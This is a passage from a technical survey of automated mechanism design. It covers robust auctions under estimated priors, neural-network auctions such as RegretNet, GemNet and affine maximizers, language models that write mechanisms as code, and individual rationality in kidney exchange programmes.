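Random beliefs make the condition for BIC easier to satisfy than the condition for DSIC. With 10 signals, each type's beliefs are a point in nine dimensions, and few of the 30 types' points are weighted averages of the others, so the concavity condition for BIC holds for almost any values. The linear condition for DSIC requires one bet with 10 payments to satisfy 30 equations, which is almost never possible when beliefs are random.

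Sampling noise adds to this advantage. Each type's beliefs come from only about 50 pairs, so types differ by chance even if the signal carries no information. At a target correlation of zero, an exact prior would give BIC and DSIC the same revenue, yet the simulation still showed a significant gap. The linear program treats these chance differences as known and bases bets on them, which a real seller could not do. Albert and colleagues conclude that BIC is likely to be particularly valuable when correlation is low, but noise also inflates the measured gain the most then.

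### Values that share the same beliefs

The earlier study *Assessing the Robustness of Cremer-McLean with Automated Mechanism Design* (Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo, 2015) drops the assumption that every value comes with its own beliefs. Bets cannot separate types with the same beliefs, so the best the seller can do within such a group is set a fixed price.

The seller can still separate one group from another with a *proper scoring rule*, a payment formula that rewards people most, on average, for reporting their true beliefs. The seller scales the payments so that an honest bidder expects to gain nothing from them and a bidder who claims another group's beliefs expects to lose more than it could gain by lying. The best revenue under BIC and interim IR is therefore what the seller would earn if it could see each bidder's group and set a separate price for it. Computing revenue this way allows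 much larger simulations than the full linear program, which, with 20 values, ran out of memory once each group included more than 10 extra values on either side.

The main simulation has 50 values and 50 distinct beliefs. With an overlap of $d$, each belief is compatible with its original value and up to $d$ neighbouring values on each side. When the values are 1 to 50 and all types are equally likely, the best revenue follows directly from the set-up.

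| Overlap | Values that fit a typical belief | Share of first-best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 5 | 92% |
| 5 | 11 | 82% |
| 10 | 21 | 69% |
| 20 | 41 | 57% |
| Complete | 50 | 51% |

With an overlap of 5, the seller usually charges the lowest value in the group, which is 5 below the group's average. The average value overall is 25.5, so this loses about a fifth of the revenue. Albert and colleagues report that a single fixed price earned 55% of the first-best on average across their simulations, and that the optimal revenue quickly approached this level. They see this as a reason nobody uses Crémer and McLean's auction in practice. But the decline is gradual, and the seller still earns well above the fixed-price revenue when a belief narrows the value to 11 of 50 possibilities.

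### A small error in the prior

In these simulations, the seller knows the prior exactly. A small example from Albert, Conitzer and colleagues (2022), *Mechanism Design for Correlated Valuations*, can show what happens when the seller is slightly wrong. A buyer values an item at 1 with probability 2/3 and at 3 with probability 1/3. The seller estimates that the signal will be high with probability 0.25 for the low type and 0.75 for the high type. It sells the item for 4 if the signal is high and gives it away otherwise. By the seller's estimate, the low type pays 1 on average and the high type pays 3, so the seller collects the first-best revenue of 1.67.

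If the true probabilities are 0.26 and 0.76, the contract costs the buyer 1.04 or 3.04 on average. Both types refuse, and revenue falls to zero. Charging 3 after a high signal and 1 after a low one instead satisfies DSIC and ex post IR, which do not depend on beliefs. This pricing rule earns 1.33 under either set of probabilities.

The seller can also protect the first contract against small errors by reducing all payments by the same amount, as Albert, Conitzer and Stone (2017) prove in *Mechanism Design with Unknown Correlated Distributions*. An error of 0.01 changes the expected payment here by at most 0.04. If the seller lowers both payments by 0.04, both types take part and the seller loses at most 0.08. The required reduction grows with the size of the bets, so it is largest when values are almost independent of the signal.

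### Constraints that hold for a set of priors

Albert, Conitzer and Stone (2017), in *Automated Design of Robust Mechanisms*, build this kind of insurance into the linear program. The seller estimates the prior from past data and also calculates, for each type $\theta$, a set $\Gamma_\varepsilon(\theta)$ of plausible beliefs about the signal. The true beliefs of all types lie in these sets with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Let $x(\theta,\omega)$ be the probability of getting the item and $\pi(\theta,\omega)$ the payment. An *ε-robust* mechanism satisfies

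$$\sum_\omega \gamma(\omega)\big[v(\theta)x(\theta,\omega) - \pi(\theta,\omega)\big] \ge 0,$$

$$\sum_\omega \gamma(\omega)\big[v(\theta)x(\theta,\omega) - \pi(\theta,\omega)\big] \ge \sum_\omega \gamma(\omega)\big[v(\theta)x(r,\omega) - \pi(r,\omega)\big]$$

for every type $\theta$, every report $r$ and every $\gamma$ in $\Gamma_\varepsilon(\theta)$. Among these mechanisms, the seller chooses the one with the highest revenue under the estimated prior. The probability $\varepsilon$ refers to the data. If the sample is unrepresentative, IC and IR may fail, and otherwise they hold for every type.

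The constraints are BIC and interim IR if each set contains only the estimate, and DSIC and ex post IR if each set includes certainty about every signal. Ex post IR is therefore the participation constraint for a seller who knows nothing about the bidder's beliefs, and a seller with better data can relax it.

Suppose the seller in the example knows only that each probability is within 0.1 of its estimate. Albert and colleagues illustrate the constraints with a mechanism that always sells and earns 1.27. This mechanism cannot be optimal, because one that satisfies DSIC and ex post IR can earn 1.33. The best robust mechanism keeps the prices of 3 and 1 but adds a small bet that charges the buyer 0.39 after a high signal and pays the buyer 0.21 after a low one.

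| Constraints | Revenue by the seller's estimate |
|---|---|
| BIC and interim IR, estimate taken as exact | 1.67 |
| Robust to errors of up to 0.1 | 1.37 |
| DSIC and ex post IR | 1.33 |
| Fixed price that ignores the signal | 1.00 |

The sets usually contain infinitely many beliefs, so the program has infinitely many inequalities. The algorithm starts with the inequalities for the estimate alone and adds others as it finds them violated, as with Border's condition. It looks for violations by solving a small linear program for each type and each possible lie, to find the plausible belief that makes honesty or participation least attractive. When linear inequalities describe the sets, as when each probability lies in an interval, computing an optimal mechanism takes time polynomial in the numbers of types and signals. The time grows exponentially with the number of bidders.

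### Revenue from estimated priors

Albert and colleagues tested these mechanisms on a bidder with values from 1 to 10 and a signal with 10 levels. The true prior was a normal distribution cut into a 10 by 10 grid, with a correlation of 0.5. In each of 200 runs, the seller estimated the prior from samples and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05. The bidder knew the true prior and told the truth, lied or stayed out, whichever was best for it.

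With few samples, the mechanism designed as if the estimated distribution were exact had negative average revenue, because the bidder exploited bets in which the seller pays out. Even with 10,000 samples, it earned no more than the best mechanism under DSIC and ex post IR. The robust mechanism matched that best mechanism when samples were scarce and earned significantly more from about 10,000 samples onwards.

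Higher correlation reduced the number of samples needed. Changing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.5 made little difference. Albert and colleagues attribute this to their cautious method, which requires all 100 estimated probabilities to fall within their intervals at once. Merging the 10 signals into two raised revenue when there were few samples, because the seller had fewer probabilities to estimate, but lowered it slightly when there were many.

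The experiment changes IC and IR together, so it does not measure the loss from ex post IR alone. Its prior also suits the robust mechanism. A normal distribution with positive correlation always satisfies the full-rank condition, so with enough data the robust mechanism can approach the first-best.

Albert and colleagues prove that if every type's beliefs are far enough from all averages of the other types' beliefs, the number of samples needed to come within a given loss of the first-best is polynomial. The bound is very loose. With 10 types, 10 signals, a minimum distance of 0.1 between each type's beliefs and those averages, and an allowed loss of 0.5, it exceeds $10^{17}$ samples.

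Without a minimum distance, no finite number of samples is enough. Albert and colleagues consider an infinite sequence of possible priors that approaches independence. Near the limit, only very large bets can separate the types, but a bidder whose beliefs match another prior in the sequence would eagerly take such bets. The seller therefore has to limit the bets, so for priors close enough to independence it earns hardly more than it would from a fixed price. For the values in the earlier theorem, a seller who knew the prior could earn almost $(T+1)/2$ times as much.

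Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues (2014) show in *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* that if the list of possible priors is finite, by contrast, the seller can collect the whole first-best under each of them. The number of samples needed is the number of candidate priors minus the dimension of the space they span. Five candidates that span four dimensions require one sample, however weak the correlation. But a seller who estimates probabilities from data can rarely reduce the possibilities to a short list.

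### Errors under DSIC and ex post IR

A poor estimate of the distribution can still cost the seller a lot of revenue under the strictest pair of constraints. *Beyond Independent Values* (Sheng and Guo, 2026) measures this loss in simulated auctions for an advertising slot in an AI assistant's answer. Language models bid on behalf of outdoor brands, and a demand signal hidden from the seller makes their bids rise and fall together. The seller fits a joint normal distribution to past bids and applies Myerson's rule to virtual values that account for rivals' bids. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

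The fitted distribution must rule out negative dependence between bidders. Under this restriction, a higher bid raises the bidder's own virtual value and never raises a rival's, so the auction satisfies DSIC and ex post IR even if the estimates are wrong.

With two bidders, the auction earned 37.8 cents on average, 6.1% more than the look-ahead auction and 9.2% more than Myerson's auction run as if values were independent. The winners valued the slot at 53.8 cents on average, so they kept about 30% of its value. When Sheng and Guo shuffled the bids to remove the correlation, the gain over Myerson's auction disappeared.

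They then added errors to the estimated means in an auction with four bidders. Revenue fell from 6.4% above that of Myerson's auction to 4.3% below it at the largest error, where a second-price auction with a well-chosen minimum price would have earned more. They found no violation of the incentive constraints in 28,800 checks across all the errors they tried.

The measured gain also depends on how the simulated bidders behave. Language models that judged the conversation as a whole produced bids with a correlation of 0.78. When the models were prompted to calculate a bid, the correlation fell to 0.06, and the auction earned only 2.5% more than Myerson's and less than the second-price auction with a minimum price.

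## Experiments with trained neural networks

The simulations for a single bidder needed only small linear programs. With several bidders and items, the program quickly becomes too large. Dütting, Feng and colleagues tried it in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017) for two bidders and three items, rounding each value to one of five levels. Each bidder then has 125 types, which gives 15,625 profiles, 125,000 unknowns and about 3.9 million DSIC constraints. The solver needed 69 hours, and the linear program guarantees truthfulness only for values on its grid. A neural network took just over 9 hours and produced an auction in which bidders had less to gain from lying.

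A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The linear program has separate unknowns for every profile, whereas a network uses the same weights to compute winning probabilities and payments from any profile of reports. Training draws profiles from the prior and adjusts the weights step by step to raise average revenue. The designer can choose a formula that satisfies a constraint for all weights, or penalize violations during training, which usually leaves small violations.

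### RegretNet: exact participation, approximate truthfulness

RegretNet, the network that Dütting and colleagues designed, builds in IR and penalizes violations of IC. For each item $j$, it turns scores into shares that add up to 1 across the bidders and an extra "unsold" option. Bidder $i$'s share is its probability $x_{ij}$ of winning the item. The network also computes a fraction $\tilde p_i$ between 0 and 1. When values add up across items and bidder $i$ reports $r_{ij}$ for item $j$, it pays

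$$\pi_i(r) = \tilde p_i(r) \sum_j x_{ij}(r)\, r_{ij}.$$

A truthful bidder therefore never pays more than the expected value of its allocation, so ex post IR holds even before training. The repair for lotteries described earlier extends this guarantee to every realization of the lottery.

For IC, the network relies on *regret*, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting. With weights $w$, bidder $i$'s expected regret is

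$$\text{rgt}_i(w) = E\Big[\max_{r_i} u_i(\theta_i; r_i, \theta_{-i}) - u_i(\theta_i; \theta_i, \theta_{-i})\Big].$$

If every profile can occur, zero expected regret is equivalent to DSIC. Training estimates revenue and regret from $L$ sampled profiles and minimizes

$$-\frac1L \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_i \pi_i(\theta^{(\ell)}) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\text{rgt}_i(w) + \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \text{rgt}_i(w)^2.$$

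Between rounds of adjusting the weights, the algorithm updates each multiplier by

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \lambda_i + \rho\,\text{rgt}_i(w).$$

As long as a bidder can gain by lying, its multiplier keeps rising, so the penalty for the same regret grows. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) notes that the starting values of $\lambda_i$ and $\rho$, and the growth rate of $\rho$, control the trade-off between revenue and regret.

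The algorithm estimates regret by searching for each bidder's best lie, repeatedly adjusting a false report to raise the bidder's utility. This search can miss the best lie, so measured regret may be too low. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) notes that some regret usually remains after training. Expected regret is also an average, so a figure of 0.001 could reflect a gain of 0.1 at one profile in a hundred. Dütting and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, average regret in training is close to average regret on new profiles, but this does not limit the gain at any particular profile.

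### Menus that do not depend on a bidder's own report

Other networks make truth-telling exactly optimal. Every DSIC mechanism in effect offers each bidder a menu of items or lotteries with prices, and the menu depends only on the other bidders' reports. The mechanism selects the best entry for the bidder according to the bidder's report, so a false report can never get the bidder a better one. If the menu also includes an empty entry at a price of zero, ex post IR holds for the same reason as with the "stay out" report in the linear program.

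With a single bidder, a network can learn such a menu directly. With several bidders, their favourite entries may together require more than one copy of an item. Scaling down everyone's allocations would make the outcome feasible, but the mechanism would no longer be truthful, because a bidder's report affects the other bidders' menus and choices and would therefore affect what that bidder could get.

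*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) trains a network with a penalty for conflicts, in which bidders choose the same item, and then changes prices to remove any that remain. Suppose bidder 1 chooses item A. Bidder 2 values A at 2, B at 6 and both at 8, and its menu offers B for 5 or both for 6. It would gain 1 from B alone and 2 from both, so it chooses both, which conflicts with bidder 1's choice. Raising the price of both above 7 would lead bidder 2 to choose B alone, removing the conflict.

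The new price has to work for all of bidder 2's possible values, because a bidder's menu cannot depend on that bidder's own report. For each grid point of the other bidders' values, a mixed integer program finds the smallest price changes that make the bidder prefer some available entry to every unavailable one. A solution always exists, since high enough prices would make the bidder choose the empty entry. To cover values between grid points, the program adds a safety margin based on how fast the network's menus can change. In an auction with two bidders and two items, Wang and colleagues used the trained menus to reduce the average number of binary variables in each program from 548,866 to 28.

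This design need not reduce revenue, because a large enough network can represent any DSIC auction. But training may stop short of the best menus, and the repair may overprice some entries. In Wang and colleagues' tests, which had up to 8 bidders and 10 items, GemNet earned slightly less than RegretNet. The comparison alone cannot show whether exact truthfulness caused this difference or whether RegretNet earned revenue that no truthful auction could.

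### Affine maximizer auctions

An *affine maximizer auction* generalizes VCG. The designer fixes a list of possible allocations $A_k$, a positive weight $a_i$ for each bidder and a boost $\beta_k$ for each allocation. The auction selects the allocation $k^*$ that maximizes

$$W(k) = \sum_i a_i v_i(A_k) + \beta_k.$$

Let $W_{-i}(k)$ be the same sum without bidder $i$'s own term. Bidder $i$ pays

$$\frac{1}{a_i}\Big(\max_k W_{-i}(k) - W_{-i}(k^*)\Big),$$

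so a truthful bidder's utility is

$$\frac{1}{a_i}\Big(\max_k W(k) - \max_k W_{-i}(k)\Big).$$

Bidder $i$'s report does not affect the second term, and the auction maximizes the first when the bidder reports truthfully. The difference is nonnegative if values are nonnegative. The auction therefore satisfies DSIC and ex post IR for any weights and boosts fixed in advance. *A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design* (2023) proves this for AMenuNet, a network that computes the allocations, weights and boosts from public information about the bidders and items, without access to the bids. Training can therefore maximize revenue without a penalty term for either constraint.

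For a single item and two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1, an affine maximizer with equal weights and a boost of 1/2 for not selling is a second-price auction with a minimum price of 1/2, which is Myerson's optimum. With several items, the best DSIC auction may not be an affine maximizer. GemNet earned more than the affine maximizers in every setting that Wang and colleagues tried. In one two-item setting, they fixed bidder 2's values at 0 and 0.6. AMenuNet then sold nothing to bidder 1 for a large set of bidder 1's types, while GemNet sold the first item to some of those types.

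### An upper bound on truthful revenue

Jiang, Parkes and Wang used the flows behind the dual linear program to settle how much a truthful auction could earn. Their network learns where the flow from each type should go. For one bidder and a fixed profile of the others' reports, let $f(t)$ be the probability of the full profile in which the bidder has type $t$. The network outputs the share $\Pi(t,t')$ of the flow through $t$ that goes to type $t'$, and the rest goes to $\varnothing$, the report of staying out. The total flow $\mu(t)$ through each type then solves

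$$\mu(t) = f(t) + \sum_{t'} \mu(t')\,\Pi(t',t).$$

Because every type sends at least a small share to $\varnothing$, these equations have exactly one solution. The multipliers are $\lambda(t,t') = \mu(t)\,\Pi(t,t')$, and they conserve flow whatever the network's weights are. Training lowers the resulting bound on revenue,

$$E\Big[\sum_j \max\big(0,\ \max_i \Phi_{ij}\big)\Big],$$

where $\Phi_{ij}$ is the virtual value of item $j$ for bidder $i$ at each profile.

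The earlier example of one buyer whose value is 1 or 2 shows how training can lower the bound. If an untrained network sends all flow straight to $\varnothing$, the bound is the first-best of 1.4. If half of the flow from type 2 goes through type 1, type 1's virtual value is $1 - 0.2/0.6 = 2/3$ and the bound falls to 1.2. If all of it goes through type 1, the bound falls to 1, the true optimum.

The calculation requires a finite grid, so Jiang and colleagues round continuous values up, which overstates revenue. When values are uniformly distributed, they can correct for this by routing flow from each true value to values at the same position in other grid cells. This preserves the differences between values, so each value's virtual value is that of its grid point minus the amount by which it was rounded up. For one item and one buyer with a value between 0 and 1, a grid of 1/2 and 1 gives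 a bound of 0.5. The correction lowers the bound to 0.375, and using four grid points lowers it further to 0.3125. The true optimum is 0.25.

For two bidders and two items, a grid of two values per item gives 1.5625, half the 3.125 that Yao found for values twice as large. The correction lowers the grid's result to 1.186. With 50 values per item, the corrected bound is 0.892. Jiang and colleagues could solve the linear program only up to ten values per item, where the network's bound was within 0.21% of the exact answer. The following table adds the revenue from running Myerson's auction separately for each item.

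| Uniform values, two items | Separate sales | GemNet | Upper bound | RegretNet | RegretNet's measured IC violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bidders | 0.833 | 0.876 | 0.892 | 0.908 | 0.001 |
| Three bidders | 1.063 | 1.079 | 1.120 | 1.111 | 0.002 |

GemNet is therefore within 1.8% of the best DSIC revenue with two bidders and within 3.7% with three. The true losses may be smaller, because the bounds are not exact. For one bidder and two items, where the optimum is known to be 0.549, the same grid gives a bound of 0.558, which is 1.6% too high. A finer grid lowers the bound to 0.552.

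The correction works only for uniform values. For a beta distribution that makes low values more likely, Jiang and colleagues report gaps of 5.1% and 3.55% between GemNet and the bound. These bounds apply to the rounded values, so they do not certify how close GemNet is to the optimum for the original distribution. Adding a term would make the bounds valid for that distribution, but the term is large unless the grid is very fine.

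### Revenue that no truthful auction can earn

With two bidders, RegretNet's revenue exceeds the upper bound by 0.016. No auction with DSIC and ex post IR can earn that much, so RegretNet's lead over GemNet comes at least partly from violating IC. With three bidders, RegretNet's revenue is below the bound, and may or may not be achievable under these constraints.

The excess is 16 times the measured violation. Shadow prices help explain how a small violation can raise revenue this much. If the constraints let a bidder gain up to $\varepsilon$ from any lie, the upper bound on revenue rises by $\varepsilon$ times the total flow between types. This flow is only 0.4 in the one-buyer example. With many types, a unit of flow can pass through a long chain of types before it reaches $\varnothing$, adding to the total at each step. The search for lies may also have missed some profitable ones.

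Jiang and colleagues also tested seven versions of Yao's auction with two possible values, where the exact optimum is known. Their bound matched the optimum to four decimal places in every version. RegretNet's reported revenue was above the optimum in six versions and below it in the seventh, so it is not a reliable upper or lower bound. With five bidders, RegretNet reported 7.998, which exceeds the first-best of 7.995. Individual rationality rules out revenue above the first-best, so part of the reported figure must come from numerical or sampling error.

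These revenues are also calculated as if bidders tell the truth even when they would gain by lying. The difference in revenue between an approximately truthful network and an exactly truthful one is therefore not a valid measure of the revenue lost by requiring DSIC. Reporting a small average regret does not solve this problem, because average regret does not measure how much extra revenue the violations produced.

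The same caution applies to *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2026), which reports up to 73.5% more revenue than VCG on synthetic problems and 180% more in a case study of airport slots, with small measured regret. VCG does not aim to maximize revenue, so a truthful auction might achieve some of this gain, but without an upper bound we cannot tell how much. The network also assigns fractions of bundles, which a separate procedure converts into whole assignments. Pham and colleagues state that their regret figures do not necessarily hold for the auction after this conversion.

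Approximate truthfulness matters less when the network is used only to find a candidate mechanism, which someone then proves optimal. In *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design*, Hashimoto, Kuwahara and Nonaka (2025) used RegretNet's method to solve small problems with a buyer who wants only one of several items. They guessed a general rule from the results and proved it by duality. If the buyer's values for $n$ items are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the seller should charge $(n+1)^{-1/n}$ for each item. With two items, the price is about 0.58 and the expected revenue is about 0.385. When values are uniform between $c$ and $c+1$, a single price is optimal only up to a certain $c$, which is exactly 1 for two items by their formula.

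### Affine maximizers for correlated values

Affine maximizers can also lose revenue when bidders' values are correlated, because a bidder's payment can never fall when another bidder's value rises. Suppose two bidders' values for one item are each uniform between 0 and 1 and always add up to 1. The seller can infer each bidder's value from the other bidder's report and charge the winner its full value, which averages 3/4. No affine maximizer can charge this price, because it falls as the loser's value rises. A second-price auction with a minimum price of 1/2 earns only 1/2.

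Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment*, add a fee for each bidder that depends only on the other bidders' reports. Like Crémer and McLean's fees, it leaves DSIC intact, but Sun and colleagues aim for IR at every profile that can occur, not just on average. The highest such fee is the lowest utility the bidder could have in the auction, given what the others' reports imply about its value. In the example, a second-price auction with this fee collects the full 3/4. For some single-item priors, deterministic affine maximizers earn an arbitrarily small share of the optimal revenue, but with the fee they earn all of it.

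A second network learns the fees. Its training reverses RegretNet's treatment of the constraints, since IC holds exactly and IR enters as a penalty. The loss is minus revenue plus a multiple of

$$\sum_i \max(0, -u_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the truthful bidder's utility after the fee. Computing this penalty requires no search for lies, and training took about as long as for an ordinary affine maximizer.

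Training still leaves small violations of IR. In a final step, Sun and colleagues let any bidder who would lose money withdraw, receiving no items and paying nothing. The bidder's utility becomes $\max(u_i, 0)$, so any report that was optimal before is still optimal. The auction then satisfies DSIC and ex post IR, including at profiles that never occur under the prior.

The experiments used two kinds of negative correlation between bidders' values. In the shared-total model, the bidders' values for an item are random shares of a common total. In the mixture model, one bidder's value equals 1 minus the other's with probability 0.8 and is independent otherwise.

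| Test | Affine maximizer | With fees, before opt-out | With fees, after opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared total, strong correlation, 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.748 | 0.853 | 0.826 |
| Shared total, strong correlation, 2 bidders, 5 items | 1.881 | 2.366 | 2.269 |
| Shared total, weak correlation, 5 bidders, 5 items | 1.024 | 1.041 | 1.033 |
| Mixture, 2 bidders, 5 items | 2.424 | 3.084 | 2.964 |

After the opt-out step, the fees still raise revenue by 10% to 22% in the three tests with strong correlation, but by less than 1% in the one with weak correlation. Across all twelve tests, the step lowers revenue by 0.5% to 4.2%. In the first test, the average IR violation is only 0.0011, but enforcing IR lowers revenue by 0.027, because the seller loses a bidder's whole payment when that bidder opts out. A network trained with the opt-out in place might lose less revenue.

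In the mixture model, any combination of values can occur. A bidder might value every item at almost nothing no matter what its rival reports, so exact IR without an opt-out would forbid any positive fee. The opt-out step makes the fee an optional entry charge. Bidders leave if they would gain less than the charge, and otherwise they pay it.

### Language models that write mechanisms as code

A network's weights do not show why the auction sells to one bidder and not another. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) instead have a language model write part of the mechanism as a short program. A separate program tests each candidate on sampled profiles, and the language model then combines or modifies those that scored well.

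The generated code may violate the constraints, so a fixed, hand-written procedure corrects it before each test. For a single item, the procedure finds the lowest price above which the selected bidder would always win. The bidder buys at that price if its value is high enough, and otherwise the seller keeps the item. The correction makes any generated rule satisfy DSIC and ex post IR, and the score reflects the revenue lost to the correction.

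When bidders had independent values, GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, found Myerson's virtual value formula after about 200 rounds. More capable models produced it within one or two rounds and cited Myerson when asked to explain it. Their success therefore probably came from recall, which would not help with an unsolved problem. When the researchers removed the instruction "You are a mechanism design expert", GPT-4o no longer gave the formula immediately and had to search for it.

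In a second test, on welfare, four bidders with uniformly distributed values compete for two identical units under VCG, and the designer wants to refund as much of their payments as possible without running a deficit. DSIC requires each refund to depend only on the other bidders' reports. IR holds because no refund is negative. If the proposed refunds could exceed the payments, the correction reduces each refund by the largest amount that any possible report from its recipient could require.

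| Refund rule | Average total refund | Share of average VCG payments |
|---|---|---|
| Known hand-designed rule | 0.494 | 62% |
| Code from a language model | 0.584 | 73% |
| Code trained to imitate RegretNet | 0.592 | 74% |
| RegretNet | 0.625 | 78% |

Readable code refunded 5% to 7% less than the network. In a third test, with one item and two correlated bidders, the generated code earned 0.3857, the same as a version of Myerson's auction. RegretNet earned 0.3878, or 0.5% more, but Liu and colleagues do not establish whether an exactly truthful auction could earn that much.

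### Inside a trained auction

Researchers can also examine an existing network without replacing it. In *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse CITransNet, an approximately truthful network, in an auction with two bidders and five items. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents CITransNet's internal numbers as combinations of a few features from a list of 512. Replacing the original numbers with these approximations changed total payments by only 0.0005 on average.

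Kong and colleagues then varied the strength of one feature at a time, from zero to twice its normal level. For 165 features, this moved an outcome such as revenue or a bidder's utility steadily in the predicted direction. They searched again for profitable lies at each level. Strengthening 26 of these features significantly raised measured regret, while strengthening 17 significantly lowered it. Doubling one feature that raises bidders' utility increased average regret by 0.033. The reductions were much smaller, with none above 0.001 per unit of feature strength. Such tests can show which parts of a network affect IC, but they rely on the same imperfect search for lies and cannot certify that an auction is truthful.

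A separate network for selling a single item, trained without Myerson's rule, had a feature that was almost inactive when Myerson's auction would not sell the item and much stronger when it would. Switching the feature off moved the network's allocations and payments slightly further from Myerson's, and doubling its strength moved them slightly closer.

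## Evidence from kidney exchange programmes

Kidney exchange programmes use computed mechanisms to choose real transplants, so their records show how participants behave when a mechanism does not guarantee that taking part is worthwhile. Many people with kidney failure have a relative or friend who would give them a kidney but has an incompatible blood or tissue type, and these patients can swap donors. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of such transplants in the United States at about 800 a year. According to *IP Solutions for International Kidney Exchange Programmes* (Biró, Gyetvai and colleagues, 2019), ten European countries had national programmes by 2019 and typically chose new exchanges every three months.

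In a *cycle*, each pair's donor gives a kidney to the next pair's patient, and the last donor gives to the first patient. Surgeons operate simultaneously so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney, and this usually limits cycles to two or three pairs. A *chain* starts with an altruistic donor, who gives to a stranger. Chains can be longer because the operations don't have to be simultaneous. They account for about 90% of transplants at the National Kidney Registry (NKR), the largest US platform.

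### The participation constraint for hospitals

Hospitals decide which patient-donor pairs to submit, so each hospital is an agent and its type is its list of pairs. A hospital can hide pairs and arrange exchanges among them itself. Researchers usually assume that a hospital wants as many transplants as possible for its own patients.

Let $x_c$ be 1 if the platform carries out cycle or chain $c$, and 0 otherwise. Let $n(c)$ be the number of patients who receive a kidney in $c$, and $n_h(c)$ the number of them from hospital $h$. If $m_h$ is the most transplants that hospital $h$ could arrange alone, the platform can solve the integer program

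$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & \sum_c n(c)\,x_c\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{c \text{ includes } j} x_c \le 1 && \text{for every pair or altruistic donor } j\\
& \sum_c n_h(c)\,x_c \ge m_h && \text{for every hospital } h.
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line is the ex post individual rationality constraint, in which the outside option depends on the hospital's type. Almost every country forbids paying for kidneys, so the platform cannot use money to compensate a hospital for a lost transplant.

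In *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange*, Ashlagi and Roth (2014) use an example with four patient-donor pairs to show how individual rationality can reduce the number of transplants. Hospital 1 has two pairs that can swap with each other. One of them could instead join a three-way cycle with two pairs from hospital 2. The cycle produces three transplants, but hospital 1 gets only one, whereas the swap would give it two. Individual rationality therefore requires the platform to choose the swap, which reduces the total from three transplants to two.

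When cycles can include up to three pairs, IR can halve the number of transplants. Suppose hospital 1 has three pairs that form a cycle, and two of them could each join a separate cycle with two outside pairs. The two outside cycles would produce six transplants, but hospital 1 would get only two of them, so IR requires the internal cycle, which produces three. If cycles can include up to $k$ pairs, IR reduces the number of transplants to $1/(k-1)$ of the maximum in the worst case. If the platform allows only two-way swaps, IR doesn't reduce the number of transplants, because the platform can always rearrange a smaller set of swaps into a largest one without dropping any patient.

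### Why the loss is small in large pools

Patients with blood type O can only receive kidneys from type O donors, who can give to anyone of a compatible tissue type. A pair with a type A patient and a type O donor, written A-O, is therefore valuable to a platform. O-A pairs are plentiful, and many of them will go without a transplant whatever the platform does. The platform can therefore choose one hospital's O-A pairs over another's, which gives that hospital more transplants without changing the total number.

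Ashlagi and Roth prove that, in almost every large random pool, requiring individual rationality reduces the number of transplants by at most about one per hundred pairs. Most of this loss comes from hospitals that can swap an AB-O pair with an O-AB pair internally. The best use of the AB-O pair is a three-way cycle with an O-A pair and an A-AB pair, so each internal swap loses one transplant. The theorem requires that hospitals not be too large. In simulations, hospitals with up to at least 70 pairs met this condition. No hospital had enrolled more than 10 pairs in a month at either of two large US platforms.

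Ashlagi and Roth also simulated smaller pools, drawing blood types and tissue sensitivities from US distributions. Hospitals had 10 pairs on average, and cycles could include up to three pairs. The last column shows the total, including internal exchanges, if the platform ignores IR and every hospital first matches as many of its own pairs as it can.

| Hospitals | Largest possible total | Largest total with IR | Total if hospitals withhold pairs |
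|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.44 | 51.72 | 44.79 |
| 12 | 64.19 | 63.44 | 55.26 |
| 14 | 76.72 | 75.89 | 66.18 |
| 16 | 88.81 | 88.08 | 76.89 |

In simulations with 16 hospitals, requiring IR reduces the number of transplants by 0.8%, while hospitals withholding pairs reduces it by 13%. The simulated pools contain no chains, and Ashlagi and Roth warn that real pools have many more patients who are compatible with very few donors. The comparison also assumes that hospitals submit all their pairs once IR holds, which IR alone does not ensure.

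### Getting hospitals to submit every pair

Suppose seven patient-donor pairs are numbered 1 to 7, and each can swap only with its neighbours in the numbering. Hospital 1 has pairs 1, 4, 5 and 6, and hospital 2 has pairs 2, 3 and 7. At least one patient must go without a kidney. If that patient is from hospital 1, the hospital can hide pairs 5 and 6 and swap them itself. A platform that maximizes transplants will then match 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, so all of hospital 1's patients receive a kidney. If the unmatched patient is from hospital 2, that hospital can get kidneys for all its patients by hiding pairs 2 and 3 and swapping them itself.

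To satisfy DSIC, the platform must sometimes make only one swap when hospitals report the smaller pool, even if no hospital has hidden anything. Ashlagi, Fischer and colleagues (2015) use this example in *Mix and Match* to prove that no deterministic DSIC mechanism can guarantee more than half of the maximum number of transplants, and that no randomized one can guarantee more than seven eighths. These limits apply even to two-way swaps, for which IR alone does not reduce that maximum.

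If dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC) covers all of a hospital's transplants, including those it arranges internally, it implies individual rationality (IR), because reporting truthfully must be at least as good for the hospital as hiding all its pairs and matching them itself. DSIC does not imply IR if it covers only the transplants that the platform arranges. *Incentive-Compatible Kidney Exchange in a Slightly Semi-Random Model* (2021) describes a chain mechanism in which a hospital never gets more transplants from the chain by hiding pairs, but the hospital with the altruistic donor might do better by keeping that donor for its own patients.

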